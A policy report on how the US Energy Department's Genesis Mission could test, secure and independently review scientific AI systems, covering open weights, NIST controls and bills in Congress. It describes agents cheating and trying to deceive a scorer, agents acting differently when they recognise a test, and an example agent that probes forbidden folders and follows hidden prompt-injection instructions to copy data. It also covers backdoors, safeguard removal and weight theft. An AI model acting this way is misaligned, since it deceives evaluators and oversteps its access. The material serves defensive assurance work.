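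Agents that recognise a test do not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated because they knew that a program would score them. They believed that the scorer would read their records and looked for ways to deceive it, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. An agent might also take harmful actions because it thinks they are part of a fictional exercise. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents in its own incident believed this, so it is hard to know how they would have behaved if they had been sure that the people were real.

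Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like real work. They can use genuine past requests with ordinary file names, and avoid obvious traps such as a file called "secret passwords". They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as the Hugging Face investigators could, but this helps only when the model writes its suspicions down. A laboratory with a copy of the weights can also study the model's internal workings.

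The most useful check compares test results with monitored real use. If an agent attempts forbidden actions much more often in its first months of work than it did in testing, the laboratory should stop relying on the test results. Monitoring has to cover every step, because an agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means.

### The case for and against open weights

After releasing a hosted model, a company can still deal with most dangers that testers find by changing its safeguards, blocking a user or withdrawing the model. Nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are published. DOE therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it lets Arcee publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1 than it would need to offer the same model through its gateway.

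The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that users can then remove its safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can retrain it to comply. Hanke and colleagues cite an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 that was much more likely than the original to give information about biological weapons. Users could also add dangerous knowledge by training the model on sensitive data. The developer would have no record of what users asked, so it might never learn of the misuse.

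Hanke and colleagues want most biological data to remain public, but they object to models likely to create pandemic-level risks. They think DOE should not let anyone use its resources to develop such models unless a formal review finds that the benefits outweigh the risks, and even then it should keep the models closed. They also advise against publishing weights that someone could modify to create such a risk, even if the model is harmless at release.

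The main argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can examine the model and repeat experiments on it. The Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. If a laboratory reports that an open-weight model behaves safely, a university can download the same version and check, and scientists can repeat a result on it years later. But people cannot reproduce the training unless the developer also publishes the training data.

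Supporters can also fairly argue that keeping one model closed achieves little if people can already download others that are just as dangerous. But Genesis-Science-1 is meant to learn from material that DOE's scientists supply, so it could be better at some scientific tasks than any model now available. Its developers would therefore have to test whether it adds a new danger, even though open models already exist. A closed model is not entirely safe either, since users may get round its safeguards and thieves may steal its weights.

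The benefits to science probably justify publishing a model that stays well below thresholds set in advance. If a model crosses a threshold, or if the tests are inconclusive, DOE should keep it closed for longer, because it can still be published later. Meanwhile, DOE could give outside researchers supervised access, which would provide some of the scrutiny that open weights allow, but with less freedom to experiment.

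### Tests to run before publishing weights

The first four tests in the table follow from the recommendations of Hanke and colleagues, and the last follows from the 2026 incidents.

| Test | What the testers do | Result that should stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Have specialists test the model with its refusals switched off | It crosses a threshold set beforehand |
| Retraining | Try to remove its safeguards and add dangerous knowledge, at a cost an attacker could afford | The altered model crosses a threshold |
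| Combination | Test it together with other models, software tools and, where relevant, laboratory robots | The combination crosses a threshold |
| Uplift | Compare people who have the model with people who have no AI, and with people who use the best models already public | It gives serious new help towards mass harm |
| Unauthorised actions | Run it as an agent on long, difficult and impossible tasks in a sealed environment | It takes severe actions that ordinary users could not be expected to contain |

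The retraining test is the easiest to neglect, because it takes more work than asking the model questions and creates a more dangerous version of it. Testers would need a secure site for this test and should destroy the altered copies afterwards. NNSA would be best placed to run the nuclear tests and the NSA the cyber tests, while CAISI could bring in laboratory specialists for chemistry and biology.

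The tests are useful only if someone can act on them. Before testing begins, DOE should secure the right, in its agreement with Arcee, to stop the release of Genesis-Science-1. It should also leave enough time in the schedule to delay the release if a result is bad.

### Testing the alloy agent

The imaginary alloy agent is unlikely to help its twelve users do much harm that they could not already do, because they are trained scientists who could make most alloys without it. The right baseline is therefore what they can do with their usual tools. To assess the underlying language model's weapons knowledge, the laboratory can rely on the developer's and the government's tests, if it can obtain the results. Otherwise, it should ask specialists to test the model before connecting it to anything. The laboratory still has to test whether a user could get the agent to propose a dangerous recipe,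 for example by describing a forbidden metal under another name.

The hazard claim also needs a numerical limit, because "rare" is too vague to test. Suppose the laboratory decides before testing that the agent must attempt a forbidden action in fewer than 1 run in 100 (all numbers here are illustrative). The laboratory builds a copy of the agent's working environment with stored simulation results and no connection to real equipment. It then gives the agent 300 ordinary requests, based on real ones, and 100 impossible ones, such as asking for an alloy stronger than the six approved elements can produce.

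The agent attempts nothing forbidden on the ordinary requests, and those runs support the target at 95% confidence. On the impossible requests, it tries four times to open files outside its project folder, apparently looking for better data, and the operating system blocks it each time. Four attempts in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, so these runs do not support the target. Averaging all the results would give 1%, which would hide the problem and depend on how many impossible requests the testers had included.

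Four blocked attempts are also weak evidence that the restrictions always work. The laboratory should test the restrictions without the agent, by submitting 300 forbidden recipes directly to the robotic laboratory's form and trying to reach forbidden folders in every way its security staff can devise. All twelve scientists may use the agent on the same afternoon, so the laboratory should then run twelve copies at once and check whether they exchange messages through the project folder.

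The laboratory cannot exclude impossible requests from the approved use, because scientists would not know which requests were impossible. It could instead let the agent end a run by reporting that it found no suitable alloy, and could stop any run after the first blocked action so that a person can review it. These changes would alter the system, so the laboratory would have to repeat the tests with new impossible requests before accepting the claim.

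## Protecting the model, its data and the computers

If someone alters the model's weights or adds false measurements to its database after testing, the laboratory is no longer running the system it approved. Security guards against such changes, and the Genesis order covers it in more detail than any other part of trustworthiness.

The White House order names three kinds of security requirement for the American Science and Security Platform. Classification rules govern who may see secret information, supply-chain security covers where the hardware, software, models and data come from, and federal cybersecurity standards, most of which NIST writes, cover government computers in general. DOE must also set uniform and stringent rules for outside partners who use the datasets, models and computers, including compliance with privacy and export-control law. The order only encourages other agencies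 that contribute data to adopt security measures suited to the risk, though other federal law already requires them to protect their systems.

### What DOE has published

The order gave the Secretary of Energy 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to develop a plan for bringing in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies, with "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures". FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* described this as a strategy for protecting the data that powers the Platform. DOE does not seem to have published any version of the plan by late November, although the order does not require it to.

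The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* promises a platform that works in open, restricted and classified environments and protects data and models at each level. A companion sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, covers fine-grained access control, audit records and digital provenance, all of which the team was still "standing up".

*AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a set of slides by the data team's co-lead, lists data security standards, a cybersecurity framework and methods for assessing risk among the major challenges ahead. Grisham presented the slides in May, after the deadline for the plan. The basic security rules for sharing data were evidently still not settled, though DOE may have finished the plan on time and left the standards for later.

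Under the design in the slides, each group that owns data keeps control of who can use it and signs a "data contract" to join the Platform. The people who know the data best would therefore decide who sees it. But protection may be uneven, because an agent that combines data from ten owners has to respect ten sets of rules.

DOE's chief AI officer, Conner Prochaska, says that speed is no excuse for skipping security. The department has had policies and rules for decades and "those don't bend", he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department's CIO office is here to 'feed' the Genesis Mission team*. But rules that DOE wrote for people may not settle what an agent can do on a person's behalf. Grisham lists the difference between human and agent access as another open problem.

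### What needs protection

An attacker can read something secret, alter something people rely on, or stop a system from working. The first two do the most harm to scientific AI, as the table shows.

| | If an outsider reads or copies it | If an outsider alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and stored papers | Unpublished or export-controlled results get out | The model learns or retrieves false facts |
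| Weights | A thief can run the model without its safeguards and look for traces of its training data | Earlier tests no longer apply |
| Prompts and results | A rival learns what a project is working on | Scientists act on a result that the system never produced |
| Software and connectors | Attackers can search the code for weaknesses | One altered package can affect every run |
| Connected instruments | Their settings may reveal the work | Wrong commands can ruin equipment or injure someone |

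The Platform will have many entry points. One component, the American Science Cloud, is meant to let Department of Energy (DOE) scientists move data between sites, train models and control instruments, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies page *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research to Strengthen US Grid*. FedScoop reported from the July demonstration that users can also connect tools they have built themselves. DOE wants partners to bring data, models and computing to the Platform through open interfaces, with a rotating six-person council to assess the technical side of new partnerships. Each addition makes the Platform more useful, but DOE also has to check its supplier.

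### How attacks and leaks happen

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds false or specially written material to the data that a model learns from or looks up. This can create a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that NIST named both among the risks of AI agents. Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor. If the trigger appears in 1 request in 10,000, a test of 300 random requests has a 3% chance of including it. Laboratories therefore have to control the training data as well as test the model's output. Honest mistakes in the data, such as a table with the wrong units, can do similar damage.

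Stealing a model means copying a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes, and a network that carries 10 gigabits a second could move that in under half an hour. But a service that sends 1,000 people 100 tokens a second each, at about four bytes a token, needs only 0.4 megabytes a second. Capping outgoing traffic at that rate would stretch the theft to about 58 days, or two weeks if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, and give security staff time to notice it. Many laboratory machines also send out large simulation files, so the cap is practical only if the weights are kept on machines that do not.

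Agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack that ordinary software mostly does not face. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. For example, an attacker could add a line to a scientific paper, in white type that a scientist would not see, instructing any AI system that reads it to copy the project's files to a certain address. Developers can train a model to ignore such lines, but some will still work. The damage then depends on whether the agent can both reach secret data and send it out, so a laboratory can prevent much of the damage by blocking either one.

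Information can also leak between users who share a system. A fault in the service might show one person's stored conversation to another, or a search tool might return documents that the user has no right to open. Retraining a model on restricted data makes leaks harder to prevent because the model, unlike a database that checks each reader's permissions, has no dependable way to use the data for one person and withhold it from another. The safe rule is to give such a model only to people who may see everything in its training data. Logs need the same care. Grisham proposes storing agents' reasoning and results beside the data they concern, which could help later users but would create a large new collection of other people's unpublished ideas.

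The remaining danger is that facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, even without an attacker or a fault. For example, delivery dates, staff travel and a building's power use might each be public but together show when a plant makes a classified part. US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts for this reason. Checking every combination by hand is impractical, since 1,000 documents contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Secrets had some protection because people were too slow to search most of these combinations, but an AI system built to find connections in scientific data removes that protection. If the system writes a sensitive combination on an unclassified computer, staff must also find and remove it from logs and backups. Grisham's list of unsolved problems also includes these "mosaic effects".

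### Open facilities and classified systems

DOE built many of its supercomputers and instruments for outside users, so it cannot protect them by keeping outsiders off, as most companies can with a valuable computer. The first year of Genesis projects involved 369 institutions, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

Letting people sign on to the Platform with their own institution's identity is convenient, and staff can cut off a departing researcher in one place. But DOE then depends on the security of every institution. If each of 369 institutions had an independent 1% chance a year of having an account stolen and used on the Platform, the chance of at least one such break-in in a year would be 98% (1 − 0.99<sup>369</sup>). The 1% is illustrative, but DOE should plan for a stolen account and limit what any one account can reach.

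Few outsiders can attack a classified system, but few can examine one either, and the need for a clearance may rule out the best specialist on a kind of model. Information moves much more easily into a classified network than out of it, so a laboratory that finds a fault there may be unable to send the developer the prompt that caused it. A model retrained on classified data has to remain classified, because its answers might reveal what it learned. Most outside scientists will see at most a summary of the case for trusting such a system.

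DOE is building for both settings. NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas on developing and running AI on classified data, with replies due in January 2026. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. NNSA calls this the first cloud with an enterprise authorization to process such data, and plans to run its first Genesis work there. An AI system in that cloud can rely on the cloud's locked buildings and encryption, but somebody still has to assess the system's permissions, tools and data.

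### The authorization to operate

Federal information systems need an *authorization to operate*, in which a federal official formally accepts the security risk of running the system. The process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI framework with a similar name. It has seven steps:

1. *Prepare.* The laboratory decides who is responsible for the system and where its boundary lies. The alloy agent's boundary should include the paper collection and the form for sending recipes, as well as the computer that runs the model.
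2. *Categorise.* Staff rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. On an unclassified system, the worst of the three ratings sets the overall level.
3. *Select.* They take the standard set of controls for that level from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and adjust it to suit the system.
4. *Implement.* They put the controls in place and record how each one works.
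5. *Assess.* Assessors read the records, interview staff and test the controls. At the moderate and high levels, they must be independent of the people who built the system.
6. *Authorise.* A senior official considers the security plan, the assessors' findings and a schedule for fixing the remaining weaknesses, then accepts the risk, sets conditions or refuses.
7. *Monitor.* Staff keep checking the controls and report changes that might alter the risk.

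The authorization is a decision to accept a security risk, and it does not show that the AI's answers are correct. An agent that always recommends the wrong heat treatment could meet every control in the catalogue, because none of them involves a high-temperature tensile test of an alloy. The word "integrity" may mislead people here, because in security, data have integrity if nobody has improperly changed or destroyed them, even if they were wrong from the start. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* likewise observes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs. A laboratory can use the authorization to support the security claim in an assurance case, but approval for scientific use needs separate evidence and a separate decision.

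### NIST's guidance for AI systems

The SP 800-53 catalogue covers software and networks in general, so NIST is writing *overlays*, which adapt the controls to particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five uses: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

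The most detailed document so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January. It starts from a moderate-level system with the standard controls already in place and explains what they mean for a model. Under *least privilege*, for instance, the organisation gives users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need. Other controls that NIST is considering would stop data from leaving the system, accept inputs only from trusted sources, separate running processes, check that nobody has altered the software, and record where components came from.

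Laboratories could apply most of these to an agent now, but the outline's two worked examples are predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. Neither involves an AI system that writes and runs its own code on a supercomputer. The assumed moderate level may also be too low for a system that controls dangerous equipment, and NIST has said it will revisit that assumption.

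NIST planned to publish the first draft overlay by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026. On 20 October, its project page still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST plans to publish the volume on agents last and hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. DOE's officials will probably have to authorise many agents before then.

Two other NIST drafts cover parts of the gap. The Cyber AI Profile, in preliminary draft since December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. It gives security tasks a priority from 1 to 3, which would help a laboratory decide what to do first.

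The other is a proposal to give each agent its own identity. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that organisations would treat agents as identifiable instead of letting them work anonymously under shared passwords. If the alloy agent used a scientist's login, it could open everything she can, and the logs would not show which of them had deleted a file. If it had its own account, staff could restrict or cancel its access without affecting hers. NIST is also asking whether an agent's permissions should change as it works. Fixed permissions seem safer for a laboratory because testers can check them in advance, although an agent with a varied job may then hold access it rarely needs.

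### Records of data, models and software

The White House order requires DOE to track the *provenance* of the Platform's first data and models, which is a record of where something came from and what people have done to it since. For a dataset, the record should cover who made the measurements, what instrument they used, who changed the measurements and what licence lets others use them. For a model, it should name the starting model, the training data and the settings. For a result, it should give the model version, the prompt, the tools and the input files.

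These records are most useful when they are linked. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a sensor gave false readings throughout March. With linked records, it can list every dataset that includes its readings, every model trained on those datasets and every alloy those models recommended. Without the links, it may have to discard far more work or, more likely, carry on without knowing what to discard.

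Grisham describes three levels of record for data. A catalogue entry lets software find a dataset, a data card gives its background and methods, and a longer datasheet, which a person should write, covers its limitations and intended use. Only "published, elite datasets" get datasheets. This saves a lot of work, but a dataset's limitations are often what a scientist most needs to know, and most datasets will lack the fullest account of them. Older data may also have gaps that nobody can now fill. In November 2026, Darío Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI still required a "huge amount of effort".

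A record of a model's version is reliable only if staff can confirm that the file on the computer is the one in the record. They can do this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. To *sign* a file, its publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the hash, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. It does not show that the contents are good, because a developer could train a model on poisoned data and sign it without knowing about the poisoning.

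A laboratory cannot calculate the hash of a commercial model that runs on the vendor's computers. It has to rely on the version name the vendor reports and a contract that requires notice of changes. It can also send the same test questions every week and look for a shift in the answers, though this could miss a small change.

### DOE's attacking and defending teams

Gil says the Genesis Mission has had a blue team to defend against its red team "from day one", and that both learn from the result. In early 2026, he told FedScoop that the teams simulate attacks by AI and that DOE would use the most powerful AI available on both sides. He said the demonstrations he had just seen already included this kind of exercise.

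This approach is sensible because an AI attacker can try far more routes than a few specialists, and repeating the exercise after each change costs little. But Gil gave no results in the interview, and DOE's April fact sheets contain none. DOE has good reason to hide the details of weaknesses it has not fixed, but it could still publish how many attacks the teams tried, how many succeeded, how long the defenders took to notice and how many weaknesses remain open. Two copies of one model may overlook the same weakness, so DOE should also use different models for attack and defence, and sometimes human attackers from outside the programme.

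### The alloy agent's security claim

The alloy agent's assurance case makes a claim about attackers "of the kind that the laboratory expects to face". Nobody can test that claim until the laboratory describes those attackers. Suppose it lists three: an outsider with one user's stolen password, someone who gets a malicious paper into the collection, and someone who tampers with the model or software before the laboratory downloads it. Suppose it also excludes a foreign intelligence service with help from an employee. That exclusion may be acceptable for unclassified work on nickel alloys, but the official who accepts the risk should see it in writing.

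The laboratory has to protect its unpublished strength measurements and any version of the model that it retrains on them. It does not need to guard the original file against theft, because the model has open weights, but it has to stop anyone from altering the copy in use. Each time the server loads the model, it compares the model's hash with the recorded one. Staff test this check by changing one weight in a copy and confirming that the server refuses to load it.

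Testers then put 300 papers with hidden instructions into a copy of the collection (all numbers here are illustrative). The agent follows the instructions in 24 of them, or 8%. The operating system blocks the agent's actions in 23 of these cases. In the remaining case, the agent writes a simulation job that copies the project's data into another group's folder. The agent itself could not have opened that folder, but its jobs run on the supercomputer under an account with wider access. The laboratory gives the jobs a separate account that can reach only the project folder, and cuts their connection to other networks. In a second test with 300 new papers, no attempt succeeds.

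If failures were random, 300 clean runs would support a failure rate below 1%. They are much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker, who can keep trying and will reuse whatever works. If 1% of malicious papers succeeded, an attacker who submitted 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim should therefore rest mainly on the account's permissions, which staff can inspect and test directly, with the 300 papers as supporting evidence.

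The remaining objection is that the model's developer, or someone who poisoned the developer's data, may have put a backdoor in the weights before publication. The hash would still match and the signature would still be valid. The laboratory cannot rule out a backdoor without the training data, and might not find one even with the data. The restricted account limits what a backdoor could do to other computers, and strength measurements would expose some false predictions. The objection should stay open in the assurance case, as it would for any model whose training the laboratory cannot examine.

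## Independent review, approval, monitoring and withdrawal

The laboratory that wants to use the alloy agent also wrote its use statement, chose the test requests, ran the tests and counted the failures, so all the evidence in the assurance case so far comes from people who want the agent to pass.

DOE has the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. It sponsors Genesis-Science-1, its scientists help design the evaluations and validate the results, and its laboratories will run and use the model. The laboratories may also have to assess models from companies that contribute to the Genesis Mission. A laboratory that reports a serious fault in one of these models might annoy a partner whose free tokens its own scientists rely on.

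This can affect the results even when everyone is honest. Suppose 5 of the agent's 124 reliability runs contain a serious undetected error, which is too many to pass. If the team blames a broken simulation code for 3 of them and excludes those runs, the agent passes with 2. The team may be right about the code, but it should not decide alone whether to exclude the runs.

### The case for internal review

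The laboratory's own staff know the system best. They can open the simulation files, visit the furnace and find faults early, when repairs are cheap. An outsider who comes for a week sees mostly what the team shows them.

The case for government review is stronger for classified work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to require NSA reviews of powerful models, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances would matter less for work on nickel alloys, but few outsiders know that subject well.

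Existing rules require some separation between developers and reviewers inside an organisation. M-25-21 calls for comments from a reviewer who took no part in development, and DOE's quality order requires people other than the designers to verify a design. But these reviewers may still work for the same director as the project team, and may hesitate to delay a project the director has promised to DOE.

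The two kinds of review can be combined. Insiders can produce most of the evidence, while an outside reviewer picks some of the tests, sees every failed run and decides which objections stay open. This takes much less effort than repeating all the work, and it gives the outside reviewer a say in the decisions that a conflict of interest is most likely to affect.

### Who could review a laboratory's system

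| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another national laboratory | Usually a different contractor, but the same DOE funding | Good, including for much classified work | Strongest on the science | None, unless DOE grants it |
| CAISI | Outside DOE, but part of the same administration | By agreement | Strong on testing models, weaker on materials or reactors | None |
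| DOE's inspector general | Inside DOE, but reports to Congress as well as the Secretary | Legal right to DOE's records | Strong on audits and investigations, weak on AI and science | None; can publish findings |
| Private auditor | No tie to DOE, but depends on whoever pays | By contract; clearances are a problem | Varies | None, unless a contract grants it |
| New statutory body | Strongest, if the law protects its members and budget | Whatever the law grants | Depends on whom it can hire | Whatever the law grants |

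Another laboratory would be the best judge of whether an alloy test was sound. However, two laboratories that review each other's systems every year have a reason to be lenient. DOE could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers itself, changing them regularly and paying them from a budget the project does not control.

CAISI has too little money to review hundreds of Genesis projects. It could more usefully test the models that many projects share and give every laboratory the results. The inspector general could check the reviewers, for example by finding out whether a laboratory ran the tests it reported and whether anyone pressured the testers.

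Private auditors would add independence from DOE, but they too would find the technical work increasingly hard. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers. She says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is more difficult to understand why they act as they do.

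No existing reviewer in the table can order a laboratory to stop using a system. DOE could solve this by stating in the laboratory's contract that an approval is invalid without the reviewer's signature. This requirement would make sense only where an unnoticed error could do serious harm. For a literature assistant, a reviewer from another department could be enough.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

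Executive Order 14409, which covers the cyber capabilities of frontier models, creates a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that the order lets the NSA Director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If a scoring mistake put a dangerous model just below the threshold, nobody outside the process would have the expertise and access to notice.

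The criticism is mostly fair, because the Director makes the final decision and the other agencies and officials involved all work in secret for the same government. But power is not quite as concentrated as the paper suggests, since other agencies help build the tests and the Director has to consult several officials first.

The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not rely on money from AI developers because their outside work is limited. Federal agencies would still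 make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, which uses outside assessors to examine cloud services for government use.

The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. It acknowledges that outside assessment would take time and money, but argues that the burden would be manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

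One weakness is that these centres are independent of the developers but not of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A centre that often disagreed with the Director might worry about its next contract. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second group of experts would see the tests and could put its disagreement in writing. It would be stronger if the assessors also sent their findings to the congressional intelligence committees.

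DOE could use the same centres for its own systems, but it would have to choose them carefully. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are also FFRDCs sponsored by DOE, so being an FFRDC does not make a reviewer independent of DOE. MIT Lincoln Laboratory would be freer than Argonne to criticise Genesis-Science-1, though it might need help with some of the science.

### The nuclear safety precedent

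DOE has long experience of approving dangerous work at sites it owns. Under its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, the contractor that runs a nuclear facility writes a *documented safety analysis*, which describes the hazards, the possible accidents and the controls that prevent them or limit the harm. The analysis requires DOE's review and approval.

The contractor must screen later changes. If a change could make an accident more likely or more severe, or create a new kind of accident, it raises an *unreviewed safety question*, and the contractor needs DOE's approval before going ahead. If staff discover that the analysis may be wrong, the contractor must put the facility in a safe condition and tell DOE. Any restrictions stay in place until the contractor has evaluated the problem.

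This still leaves DOE approving its own facilities. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the ones used for defence work. The President appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent. The Board can inspect sites, hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot close a facility or fine anyone. It makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject them. An adviser can therefore have influence without the power to give orders, provided that the Secretary has to respond publicly to its advice.

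A laboratory could apply several of these rules to AI, including approval before use, screening of every change and, when a problem arises, making the system safe before arguing about the cause. Congress could also give an AI review board the same right to a public answer.

The comparison fails in other ways. DOE grades nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and there is no similar quantity for AI. A small model that controls a furnace may be more dangerous than a huge one that summarises papers. Engineers can also use well-understood physics to estimate the worst release from a building, but nobody can list everything a language model might do.

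A nuclear facility may operate for decades with few major changes, whereas a company may replace its AI model several times a year. If each approval took a year, scientists would always have an outdated model or would find ways around the process. Withdrawal also differs, because a facility's radioactive material stays in the building after a shutdown, while copies of a withdrawn model may be anywhere.

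The nuclear approach therefore suits AI that controls hazardous equipment or supports a nuclear safety decision, but it would waste effort on most other laboratory AI.

### What the bills in Congress would change

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make DOE the industry's main tester. DOE would have 90 days to set up a programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and give DOE whatever it asked for, which could include the weights and training data. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

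However, developers would not have to pass the tests. DOE would send them a report on the risks, and they could release the model even if the risks were serious. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley presents the testing as a way to inform Congress and the public. Within 360 days, DOE would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing.

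The bill would worsen DOE's conflict of interest, because DOE would test its partners' models, their competitors' models and perhaps its own. The bill contains no conflict-of-interest rules, and it requires independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

Many laboratory models would also be too small to qualify. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT model, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. If Genesis-Science-1 used 50 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 6% of the threshold, despite having around a trillion parameters.

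The ATOMIC Act, a narrower House bill, fits the laboratories' expertise better. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the laboratories would test models only for nuclear risks, and only models from developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years.

The U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have NIST work with DOE on a pilot programme of testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests) to develop standards for evaluating the AI that federal agencies use. A working group of up to ten people from government, industry and universities would first write a strategy. The group would have to consider standards for reliability, performance, security and the limits of a system's use, among other things. The bill would give reviewers common methods that they badly need, but it would not require any agency to reject a system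 that did poorly.

The Great American AI Act draft, which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has the most detailed rules on independence. It would have CAISI license private auditors, who would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every six months and give it access to unredacted records. The auditor would have to report any important limit on what it could see, and a named person would sign the findings. CAISI would get $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. The draft would also have DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a testbed programme, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

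These audits would probably not cover the laboratories. They would apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Arcee almost certainly earns less. The draft also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor might not have to consider what a weapons laboratory does with a model.

In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the exclusion for federal activity and reserves the licensed assessments for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers would still need a yearly outside audit if they had spent at least $1 billion. Under the draft, auditors could have lost their licence if a model they had checked proved unsafe. The FRONTIER Act makes the licensing rules fairer by letting auditors keep their licence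 if they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the AI Risk Evaluation Act's latest action as referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025* lists that bill as in committee too. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September 2026, but Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the Speaker of the House did not plan to act on AI before the election. Bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

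Democrats will control both chambers after that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for frontier AI safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Trump will still be President. DOE should not wait for Congress, since it can put most of the useful rules into its own contracts.

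### The decision and who signs it

One named official should make the decision and sign it. This person needs the authority to stop the system, enough time to read the assurance case and no personal stake in the result. A project leader has a stake. A laboratory director may have one too, because DOE grades the contractor's work every year and the grade affects the contractor's fee. For the alloy agent, the head of the laboratory's safety office would be a reasonable choice. For a nuclear safety calculation, a federal official who already approves safety analyses should decide. The official who signs the authorization to operate accepts only the security risk, so that signature cannot replace the one described here.

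If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the official can approve a limited trial to gather more. The trial needs an end date, a maximum number of runs, extra checks and written rules for stopping early. Without an end date, it can easily become permanent use on weak evidence. M-25-21 exempts certified small pilots from its minimum practices, but the laboratory should still finish the hazard tests before the trial starts, because a furnace can injure someone during a pilot as easily as afterwards.

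Even if the evidence is good enough for regular use, the official can attach conditions, such as a ban on overnight runs or a limit on how many copies run at once. Each condition should address a particular objection in the assurance case. Otherwise, nobody will know later whether it is safe to remove.

An official who refuses a system should explain what evidence would change the decision. DOE should keep a list of refusals that all the laboratories can see, so that a team cannot take the same system to a more lenient official without mentioning the earlier refusal.

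When the laboratory cannot meet a requirement, the official may consider a waiver. For example, if a company will not disclose its training data, nobody can check whether the data contained the test answers. The laboratory could compensate by testing the model on alloys that nobody has measured. The waiver should name this substitute, give the reason for it and have an expiry date. A deadline is not a good reason for a waiver, because a late project carries the same risk.

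### Testing, monitoring, training and oversight

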